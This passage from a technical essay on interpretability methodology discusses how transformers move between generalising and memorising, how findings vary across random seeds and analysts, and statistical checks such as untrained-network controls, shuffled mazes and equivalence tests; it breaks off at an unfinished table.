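|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | The first attention layer averages the whole sequence, and a feed-forward block turns the average into a prediction |
| Generalise from pairs | The first attention layer attaches to each state the one before it, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed (an induction head) |
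| Memorise, using single states | The first attention layer averages the sequence, and the feed-forward blocks combine the average with the current state to retrieve a stored table |
| Memorise, using pairs | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last feed-forward block retrieves a stored table |

In the last circuit, the average is a task vector, a summary of which chain produced the sequence. If $\lambda$ encodes a pair of neighbouring states and $\psi$ is the final retrieval step, the prediction after state $s_n$ is

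$$\hat\pi = \psi(s_n, \varphi), \qquad \varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}$$

Gibson and colleagues took $\varphi$ from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted according to the first chain's table. The maze study lacks this kind of causal evidence for its decoded variables.

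A task vector can also support generalisation. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average uniformly, which rules out an induction head. Transformers still went through all four phases if they had about as many dimensions as there are possible pairs, so we can't identify the circuit from good performance on new chains. The phases also survived most of the other changes to architecture and data, but a one-layer model had neither of the pair-based phases.

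### Two thresholds

Every model began by generalising from single states. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, using single states at first and gradually moving to pairs. Those trained on more chains suddenly switched to generalising from pairs.

This first threshold depends on whether the model learns the induction head or memorises the chains faster. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the value of $K$, but memorising is slower when there are more chains. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the model learned each circuit. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state tenfold, the threshold roughly doubled, although the data and architecture were unchanged.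 When they gave the model the identity of the chain, which made memorising faster, the threshold rose about tenfold.

The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to come from a limit on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing a hidden layer from the last feed-forward block lowered this limit about tenfold, so it depends on model size as well as data.

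Between the thresholds, a model generalises from pairs first and memorises later. The time this takes grows steeply as $K$ approaches the second threshold $K_2^*$:

$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^{2}}$$

Ignoring an offset in the fit, the general solution would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from this pattern. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the models memorise, gives about 5,000.

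### Findings that depend on when training stopped

A researcher who examined a model trained on 200 chains would find an induction head soon after the model's sudden improvement, but a circuit for recognising chains much later in training. The researcher could describe either mechanism correctly and still be wrong to call it the only way the model solves the task.

Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear during training and later vanish. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the eventual switch to memorising is unsurprising if memorising gives a lower training loss. Memorising could also give a lower loss in the maze, because some training examples have a context that has not yet reached the reward.

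Memorising would look different in the mazes than in the Markov chains. The chains all share the same ten states, so a model has to read a good part of a sequence to recognise its chain. But each maze has its own stimulus codes, so a model that had memorised a maze could identify it from a single code and choose the right move without reading its memories.

One can test whether the model has memorised a training maze by putting the agent on the path from the root to the reward and giving the model only memories from before the reward appeared. Those memories don't show where the reward is, so a model that hadn't memorised the maze would choose the correct turn only at chance. Accuracy well above chance would therefore show memorisation.

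Validation curves are more useful for this question than for the question of width, because memorised answers don't help in mazes with new codes. If memorising replaced the general method during the 250-epoch run, validation loss should eventually rise while training loss keeps falling. But accuracy might hardly change in the tree mazes, where moving towards the root is nearly always correct.

Memorisation is less of a concern for the tree analyses than for the gridworld decoding. Fang and Rajan ran the tree analyses on the full tree with new stimulus codes, so whatever they found helps the model with a maze it can't have memorised, at least at the point when training stopped. The gridworld test set had only two goals, so they fitted and tested their decoders on 600 tasks from the model's own training set. The tasks used for testing were new to the decoders, but the model had already trained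 on them for up to 25 epochs. If the model had memorised some of their answers, the decoders could pick up traces of those answers as well as anything the model computed from its context. Repeating the decoding with the same 21 goals and new stimulus codes would remove this doubt.

### The number of tasks and their variety

Turnbull and Simon offer another explanation of why models generalise before they memorise. They studied kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and so can't build new circuits during training. As the number of training examples grew, it still went through the same sequence, first predicting from the average training task, then approximating the general solution, and finally moving towards memorising.

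They show that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. If the training tasks average out to zero, the simplified prediction for a new input $x_{L+1}$, given $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, is

$$\hat f \approx \frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\, x_i^{T}x_{L+1}$$

This formula contains none of the training tasks, so it also works for new ones. The full memorising solution adds more complicated terms, which depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and take longer to learn. On this view, a model generalises because it hasn't yet finished fitting its training data.

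This implies that the number of tasks is a poor measure of diversity. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each, varying one of these finer statistics, the fourth-order cumulant. Reducing it to 0.3 times its usual value delayed memorisation, and when they removed it, the transformer continued to generalise throughout training. In another experiment, a network with fixed features generalised almost perfectly from only four tasks in three dimensions, because Turnbull and Simon had chosen tasks spread evenly around zero.

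The two accounts are partly compatible. Gibson and colleagues drew their chains at random, so their larger sets were also more representative of all possible chains, and the threshold of 94 may partly reflect that. But they also moved the threshold without changing the data, by slowing one circuit, so the statistics of the tasks can't fully explain it.

Diversity also depends on how broad a range the training tasks cover, and adding more tasks from a narrow region does not make up for a lack of breadth. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each regression task as a direction on a sphere and trains models only on directions within a certain angle of one pole, where 180 degrees would cover the whole sphere. Models could handle tasks near the opposite pole once that angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of dimensions.

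Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact error formula for a simplified transformer and found that greater diversity in training could improve or worsen performance, depending on how well the training tasks matched the test tasks. For the tree model, which is tested in the full tree, adding many sparse trees might well worsen performance.

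### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Large datasets in in-context reinforcement learning often contain few tasks. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) used 160,000 training trajectories in a dark 10 by 10 room, but these covered only 80 goals. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) varied the number of goals and the number of learning histories separately in a gridworld with 80 possible goals. With only 10 goals in training, none of the methods it tested generalised, even with 1,000 learning histories.

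*OmniRL* (2025) found that the number of training tasks also affects whether an agent identifies a familiar task or learns more generally from its context. Agents that focused on identification needed less experience in familiar tasks but often failed to generalise. This resembles the trade-off in the Markov chains, though these results concern performance, not circuits.

The agent that *Vintix* (2025) trained on 87 tasks couldn't yet handle significantly new ones. It reached 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door but did no better than chance at picking objects from a bin. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) applied decision pretraining, the maze model's training method, to hundreds of tasks and reported clear gains on held-out ones. The method changed along with the number of tasks, so the gains can't be credited to diversity alone.

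*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studied agents that keep training as the distribution of tasks changes. A small amount of diversity helped them learn the new distributions, but a large amount hindered them. This result doesn't apply directly to the maze model, whose weights are fixed after training, but it is another reason not to assume that more diversity always shifts results in the same direction.

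### A more informative data test

A single doubling is unlikely to cross a threshold unless the training set is already close to one. In the Markov chain experiments, only two of the eleven doublings between 8 and 16,384 chains cross a threshold, the one from 64 to 128 and the one from 4,096 to 8,192. A researcher who tried any one of the other nine would probably find the same final strategy before and after, and might conclude that the amount of data doesn't matter. Fang and Rajan don't state the size of their training set, and nobody knows whether the maze task has similar thresholds or where they would be.

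A better test would vary the number of distinct tasks over several orders of magnitude. For the tree mazes, one could train models on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks, and on new tasks that never repeat, which makes memorising impossible. Each smaller set should be part of the next larger one, as in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, so that differences don't come from an unlucky selection. All the models should receive the same number of weight updates, or the effect of more tasks would again be mixed up with the effect of more training.

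The researcher would save checkpoints at logarithmically spaced steps, because important changes can happen early and quickly or late and slowly. At several checkpoints, they would measure the loss on training mazes and new ones, then repeat the attribution, masking and decoding. If the tags on the path to the reward appeared with every large enough training set and remained as training continued, the evidence for the proposed algorithm would look much stronger. If the tags appeared only for a while, the researcher would need to specify the amount of training as well as the task when reporting the finding.

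This is feasible. A run of the baseline's length takes an hour and a half, so the five models would take about 7.5 hours in total, or about 37.5 hours if all of them trained five times as long.

To test variety separately from the number of tasks, one could keep that number at 100,000 and draw the tasks from 1, 100 or 10,000 different trees, always with new stimulus codes. If the tags appeared only with many trees, the variety of shapes would matter more than the number of tasks. Changing the branching probability would then test whether the breadth of the distribution matters.

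The gridworld has little room for such a test, since training already uses 21 of its 25 possible goals. One could train on only 5 or 10 goals, or make the task richer. If the agent had to collect a key before the reward counted, there would be 600 combinations of key and goal positions. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025) goes much further and generates tasks with random transitions and rewards. For the maze model, a few randomly placed walls might be enough. They would vary the shape of the grid, so a model trained on such grids could no longer rely on the angle to the goal alone.

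## Differences between random seeds and between analysts

Two training runs differ by chance, so some of the difference between a variant and the baseline might have appeared even if Fang and Rajan had changed only the seed. To judge the effect of width, depth, stimuli or data, we need to know how much models differ when these stay the same.

Suppose kernel alignment varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one baseline model scores 0.70 and one variant 0.62. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$, so seed variation alone could easily produce this gap of 0.08. With five seeds of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.03$, and the same gap between the averages would be fairly good evidence of a real effect.

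A baseline and a variant can also match by chance. If half of all seeds produce a certain mechanism at any width, a single baseline and a single variant will both have it a quarter of the time. Fang and Rajan could have estimated the spread from their ten runs per task, but they analysed only the best one. The best of ten runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so comparing the best baseline with the best variant means comparing two unusual runs.

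### Recurrent networks that solve one task in several ways

Neuroscientists have often trained a recurrent network on a task, worked out how it functions and compared it with recordings from animals. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, questioned the assumption that one such network is representative of all networks trained on the same task. They trained 400 simple recurrent networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 time steps apart and has to produce a third after an equal wait. Some networks went through the same sequence of internal states during both waits, while others used a separate sequence for each.

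All of these networks did well on the intervals they were trained on, but they behaved differently from one another on longer ones, and some produced the third pulse before the second had arrived. Four types of solution covered 93% of the 400 networks. The most common solution among gated recurrent units, a more elaborate kind of network, appeared in none of the 400 simple networks, so training one architecture from many seeds can still fail to reveal solutions that are common in another.

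A fourth task produced much less variety. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because it requires an informative output at every moment, whereas the other three require one only at the end. The maze model also has to give only one answer, at the query token, so if they are right, its task may allow several solutions.

### What makes seeds agree

Rajan also took part in a much larger study of this kind. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds in each of 68 conditions. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave of a given frequency, and keeping track of a position from speed and direction. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed level of error,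 so all the networks in a condition performed about equally well.

"Solution degeneracy" is their term for the differences that remain among such networks. They measured these in three ways.

For behaviour, they made the trials or the delays twice as long as in training and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

For dynamics, they fitted a table $A$ to each network that predicts its activity at the next time step from its recent activity. The distance between networks $x$ and $y$ is

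$$d(x,y) = \min_{C}\left\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\right\rVert$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. $C$ can be any rotation or reflection, so two networks count as alike if they run the same process along different directions of their activity.

For weights, they compared the tables of recurrent weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$d(W_1,W_2) = \min_{P}\left\lVert W_1 - P^{T} W_2 P\right\rVert$$

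Here $P$ reorders the units, since swapping two units along with all their connections does not change the network's output. The degeneracy of a condition is the average distance over all 1,225 pairs of its 50 networks.

Distances like these need a baseline for comparison, as kernel alignment does. Huang and colleagues split the activity of a single network in two and measured the distance in dynamics between the halves. The 95% intervals for this distance lay between 0.006 and 0.102, depending on the task, and averaged about a tenth of the distance between networks. Final training losses had a standard deviation of only 1 to 18% of their mean, and the mean was below 2% of its starting value. The networks therefore reached similar losses with clearly different dynamics.

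The table gives the direction in which each factor changed the differences between seeds. They report the sizes of these effects only in plots.

| Change | Conditions | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | 15 | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | 15 | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | 12 | More alike | More alike | More alike |
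| Stronger regularisation | 26 | More alike | More alike | More alike |

They made tasks harder mainly by adding channels, so that a network had to solve several copies at once. In the comparison task they also lengthened the delay, or asked for the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve the harder tasks. Training on these tasks also moves the weights further from their random starting points, which probably explains why the weights of different networks end up further apart. Greater feature learning has the same two effects, but it also seems to overfit networks to the trained trial length, and their errors on longer trials become larger and more varied. The regularisation penalties favoured either many zero weights or weight matrices built from few independent patterns.

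Huang and colleagues mainly compared networks with 64, 128 and 256 units, and on the channel-memory task they also compared 12 widths from 32 to 512. They used muP to keep feature learning about equal across widths. With ordinary settings, wider networks still mostly had more similar dynamics across seeds, but on the channel-memory task feature learning collapsed in the wider networks and their dynamics became less alike. Fang and Rajan presumably used ordinary settings for their wider maze models, so we can't assume that those models vary less between seeds than the baseline.

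The table may not apply to the maze model, because the model's layers do not form a process that repeats over time and the published comparisons of its variants concern attribution and representations. When Huang and colleagues compared representations while ignoring how activity changes over time, the four factors no longer had consistent effects. It is safer to conclude that the task leaves room for seeds to differ, since a tree-maze model that uses the shortcut of heading for the root can handle the few other states in various ways. Training the model to report the distance to the reward as well might make seeds agree more, as the extra output did in the comparison task, but this would change the task being modeled.

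### Stable timing and unstable location

Models trained from different random seeds can develop a mechanism at about the same point in training but in different layers. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They followed nine seeds of the smallest model, with 14 million weights, through 154 checkpoints. In all nine seeds, attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the most attention to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

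These are the layers where Trott found the strongest previous-token heads, and the two results are probably related. In the original sentences, the word that settles the meaning of the ambiguous word always comes just before it. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between the two words, one of the two key heads in the main model switched its attention to "of".

If half the random seeds put the attention head in one layer and half put it in another, a researcher who compares one baseline with one variant will find the head in different layers half the time, even if the changed setting has no effect. An average location such as layer 3.5 wouldn't describe any of the models, so the researcher has to report how often each location occurs.

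Disabling two heads in layer 3 of the main model reduced its ability to separate the meanings more than disabling other heads in that layer did. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test on the nine seeds, so they compared where the heads attend in each seed but not how disabling them affects the model.

### One model and many samples of prompts

Analysts can disagree even about a single trained model. They often describe a mechanism in a language model as a circuit, a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to perform a task. A typical method for finding circuits replaces the signal along a connection with the signal from an altered prompt, measures the change in output, averages that change over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest average effect.

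Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Repeatedly resampling the same prompts with replacement and rerunning circuit discovery gave an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three tasks and three language models, with 100 resamples each. Two circuits of 100 connections have this index if they share 72 of them ($72/128 \approx 0.56$). The average was higher for fresh sets of prompts (0.79) and for reworded prompts (0.80).

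Part of the instability comes from the models themselves. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was still often about half its mean. With the fast gradient approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A few prompts can therefore determine whether a connection near the cut-off is included in the circuit.

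Changing the settings of the method had larger effects. In a version of Llama with a billion weights, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was below 0.1. Some of these circuits were poor explanations of the model. In one task they had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. But the overlap also fell to 0.09 in a task where most of the circuits differed from the model on only about 20% of inputs, and poor circuits are a weaker explanation for the low overlap there.

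Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89 of every 100 connections.

### A multiverse of analyses

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every combination of choices that a competent analyst could defend, and reports how the conclusion varies. Steegen and colleagues proposed it for psychology in 2016. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied it to GPT-2 small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should finish with "Mary".

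Seven choices gave 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit passed the analysis's own threshold, which left 7,561. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a simple claim, which stated whether the early, middle or late layers dominated and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. Nine different claims came out. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to claim $c$, the probability that two of them disagree is

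$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73.2%. The most common claim, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, accounted for 41% of the analyses. The second most common, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, accounted for 28%.

Fixing one choice at a time shows how much each contributes to the disagreement.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
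| How to score a circuit against the model | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of removed signals | 70.1% |
| Which discovery objective to use | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

In the last row's study, the seed determines which prompts the analysis samples, and every circuit comes from the same trained copy of GPT-2. The row therefore gives no evidence about how much training seeds, the kind discussed so far, matter.

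The headline figure also includes pairs of circuits that differ greatly in size. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A tiny circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one that is mostly in the early layers, in which case the two claims would differ without conflicting. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, against 42.3% for random circuits of those sizes. The discovered circuits therefore carry information about the model, but analysts would still disagree uncomfortably often about which part of it is responsible for its behavior.

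### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits that share few connections may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words, with three separate samples of prompts for each condition.

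In the largest model, circuits from the same condition had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385. Yet across all five models, a circuit did about as well on another sample's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery method picks one of many interchangeable circuits. If so, low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms, and an overlap threshold of 0.8 would reject some good explanations.

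Mahale replies with a test of whether circuits get the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two circuits' successes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It came to 0.015, so these circuits are not interchangeable.

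The same correction weakens one of the results that favor a common computation. In the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, and pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. If their errors are unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time will agree on about 79% of examples, and two that are right 96% of the time will agree on about 92%. The reported agreement is therefore close to what unrelated errors would produce. The success of the shared connections is much better evidence for a common computation.

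Mahale's result also has a weakness. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts. If being right means preferring the correct one of two names, that is about chance, and the circuits had no computation to share. Larger circuits were right on up to 95% of prompts and still had a kappa below 0.05, so their low agreement is harder to dismiss.

The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the discovery method fixed and changed the prompts, while Mahale changed the method as well. One method may keep finding versions of the same circuit while other methods find something else.

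Whether a circuit looks almost complete or fails can also depend on how the analyst tests it. Some researchers keep only the selected connections, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the connections common to all five conditions.

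To check that their approach could detect a real difference, they trained ten four-layer transformers of width 128 that differed only in their seeds. One cue meant that the model should copy an answer from the prompt, and another meant that it should use a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In six of these seven, switching off attention in the last three layers damaged copying but not use of the memorised rule, while switching off the feed-forward blocks had the opposite effect. In the same six, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

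The seventh training run produced a model as accurate as the other six, but it failed the test of separate components, which the others passed. These transformers are closer to the maze model than any of the language models are.

### From language-model circuits to the maze model

The figures for language models don't apply directly to the maze model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections among its components if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, as Mahale does. The three-layer maze model has only 262 by the same count, so researchers could test each one exactly, without the gradient approximation that adds so much noise in larger models. It also has fewer alternative routes that a discovery method could return. But each maze head has 128 dimensions and can carry several kinds of information at once, so two models could have the same circuit and still use it differently.

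Fang and Rajan did not extract circuits, so neither the 73% nor the 0.8 threshold applies to their findings, but their findings do depend on analysts' choices. In the corridor example, changing the reference input moved the middle memory's score from 1/4 to 0 for the same planner. Analysts make similar choices when they set $\gamma$ in kernel alignment and decide which attention to mask.

A small multiverse analysis would be feasible for the claim that memories in the middle of a route score lower than those at both ends. Three reference inputs, two attribution methods and two ways of handling scores (keeping them separate or adding them up for each state) make 12 analyses, which would give 120 results across all ten trained models for one kind of maze. Comparing the disagreement between analyses of the same model with the disagreement between models under the same analysis would show whether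 the results depend more on the method or on the seed.

None of the studies above can separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the analyst for a single claim, because Huang and colleagues applied one set of measures to thousands of networks and Mahale ran thousands of analyses on a single network. Running the same 12 analyses on ten six-layer maze models would also show whether extra depth changes the result more than a new seed or a new reference input does.

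## Checks to run before trusting a finding

A researcher can work through eight steps to check whether a finding depends on the model, the seed or the method. The first three need no training, so they come before the steps that take more compute.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, its level and the difference that would count as failure | Changing the standard once the results are in |
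| 2. Run the same analysis on untrained networks | Patterns that come from the input or the architecture |
| 3. Run it on shuffled mazes | Scores that would be high for any layout |
| 4. Repeat it on several seeds | Quirks of one training run |
| 5. Repeat it on variants matched for performance | Findings tied to one setting, and differences due only to unequal training |
| 6. Change the attribution's reference input | Patterns that the attribution method creates |
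| 7. Intervene in every variant | Information that is present but unused |
| 8. Report every result, including failures | A record that contains only successes |

### Writing the claim down

"The middle of the route doesn't matter" is too vague to test. A version that could be tested in each model is "In tree mazes, memories in the middle of a route get less than half the average attribution of the memories at its two ends." The researcher should also fix the context length, the test mazes and the rule for matching layers.

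Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against claims that are too specific. If the neurons in a mechanism change from model to model, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one training run. They recommend describing mechanisms at a level that holds across models. But a claim can also be too general, such as "some layer has some structure", which would survive almost any change. The generality of a claim should match how the researcher intends to use it.

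### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise give about 50 false positives.

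*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that attribution, decoding and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's first experiment, linear decoders used the activity of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive, and they beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But decoders also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the copies. In a second experiment, which decoded parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers were significantly better than the copies.

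The third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them had random weights. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so a good part of the apparent world map was present before the first layer. The figure fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through the random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that, so training had added to the representation.

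Failing this test means that successful decoding gives no reason to think the trained layers compute the decoded information. The information may still be present. For example, a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and even random layers pass that identity on.

The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation $e$ is a simple model that predicts the answers to a set of questions about the network, and its error is

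$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's real answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. In the tree maze, a question might be how the model moves when its last layer can read only certain memories. The tag explanation predicts no change if those memories are on the path from the root to the reward and involve the agent's present state.

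An interpretability estimate can go wrong in four ways. It can be noisy. The best available explanation can still fit badly. Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Or the researcher can measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by taking a decoder's success to show what the network computes. Extra seeds help only with noise. Running the same analysis on random networks often reveals a mismatch between the measurement and the claim.

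Some researchers would say that these are faults of particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. According to the paper, many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, have been statistical remedies under other names. Researchers who think a network runs one true algorithm, and that they should simply find it, still need evidence that singles it out. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many simpler features, had also seemed to find meaningful features in random transformers. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* raises a narrower objection, accepting that result but attributing part of it to the automatic system that labelled the features. If that is right, the control was still useful, because it exposed a weakness in the labelling as well as in the autoencoders.

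### Untrained networks in the maze

For the maze model, a researcher would create $B$ networks with the baseline's architecture and fresh random weights, give them the same mazes and run the same analysis. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 untrained networks, if none matches the trained model ($k = 0$), the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one matches, it rises to 0.095. Testing three layers separately calls for a stricter threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and reaching it requires at least 59 untrained networks.

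The untrained-network control matters most for the decoded tags. Fang and Rajan score that decoder by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on memories on and off the path. Always answering "not on the path" therefore scores 50%, although most memories are off the path. The floor should be higher than 50% because the move onto the goal is recognisable from its reward entry alone. That move is one of 12 on the path, whose six links can each be crossed in either direction, so a decoder that picked out only that move would score $(1/12 + 1)/2$, or about 54%, without any computation by the network. An untrained network gives the floor for everything the decoder can get from the raw input.

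*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of test "a low bar", since a trained network can differ from a random one for reasons unrelated to the claim. A stricter control would be a network trained on the same tree mazes with all rewards removed from its memories. It could learn the layout of the trees and learn to head for the root, but it would have no path to tag, so any "tags" a decoder found in it would have to come from something else.

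### Shuffled mazes

The simpler of the two ways to shuffle, described earlier for kernel alignment, is to leave the model's activity unchanged and score it against a maze whose states have been swapped around. Fang and Rajan use a similar control when they compare mazes, correlating different states as well as the same state. With few memories in the context, all the correlations were high, so the same-state correlation alone would have looked like alignment. The evidence for alignment is the gap that appeared between same-state and different-state correlations as the context grew.

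In the tree, free shuffling is too lenient, because a model that represented only each state's level (its distance from the root) would easily beat it. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need restricted shuffles. Here that means swapping dead ends only with dead ends, and junctions only with junctions on the same level. A model has to represent more than a state's level to beat these restricted shuffles.

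A researcher can also shuffle the input by exchanging the next states among the memory tokens, so that the tokens no longer describe the maze. Any trace of the maze's layout that remains in the representations must then come from the stimulus codes or from what the weights store about all mazes.

The debiased version of kernel alignment makes chance easy to calculate. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, shows that under random shuffling of $m$ states the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of

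$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m(m-3)}}$$

That is about 0.06 for the 25 states of the grid and 0.01 for the 127 states of the full tree, so a debiased score of 0.1 would be weak evidence of a map in the grid but strong evidence of some structure in the tree.

The same paper describes a problem with comparing models by their best layer. Gröger and colleagues recommend finding the best layer again in each shuffle, so that a deeper model gains no advantage from having more layers to choose from. But with the ordinary score, chance levels can differ between layers, and the highest one sets the threshold for the whole model. Suppose a three-layer model scores 0.60 and chance is 0.30 in all its layers. Its calibrated score is $(0.60-0.30)/(1-0.30) \approx 0.43$. A six-layer model scores 0.70 in a layer where chance is also 0.30, but chance is 0.65 in another layer. Its calibrated score is only $(0.70-0.65)/(1-0.65)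 \approx 0.14$, although its best layer scores higher. The debiased score avoids this problem because its average under shuffling is zero in every layer.

### Seeds, then matched variants

The next step is to analyse all the baseline's seeds, not only the best one. Five seeds are a reasonable start, but finding a mechanism in all five is evidence that it appears in most training runs, not in every run. A mechanism that appeared in only 55% of runs would still be present in all five seeds about 5% of the time.

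Variants should match the baseline in performance before researchers compare their mechanisms. Otherwise, researchers might attribute a wider model's lack of tags to its width when the model had only trained for too short a time. In the tree mazes, the models should match in accuracy at the states between the root and the reward, because overall accuracy hardly differs between them. Researchers can compare the models at checkpoints where this accuracy is equal and again at the end of training, because models matched by checkpoint may have had very different amounts of training. For the wider models, researchers also have to decide beforehand whether to adjust the learning rates with muP.

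### Testing for sameness

Two curves can overlap because the models are alike or because the measurements are too noisy to separate them. A difference that isn't statistically significant has the same ambiguity. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least that much, and looks for evidence against it. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply the standard method, two one-sided tests, to training runs. One tests whether the difference is above $-\delta$, the other whether it is below $\delta$. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For average scores that differ by $\hat\Delta$, the interval is

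$$\hat\Delta \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance between runs, $n$ the number of runs, and $t$ a factor that shrinks as runs are added.

Take the claim about attribution. For each trained model, divide the average score of the middle memories by the average score at the two ends. Suppose that five seeds of each model give these invented ratios:

| Model | Ratios | Mean | Variance |
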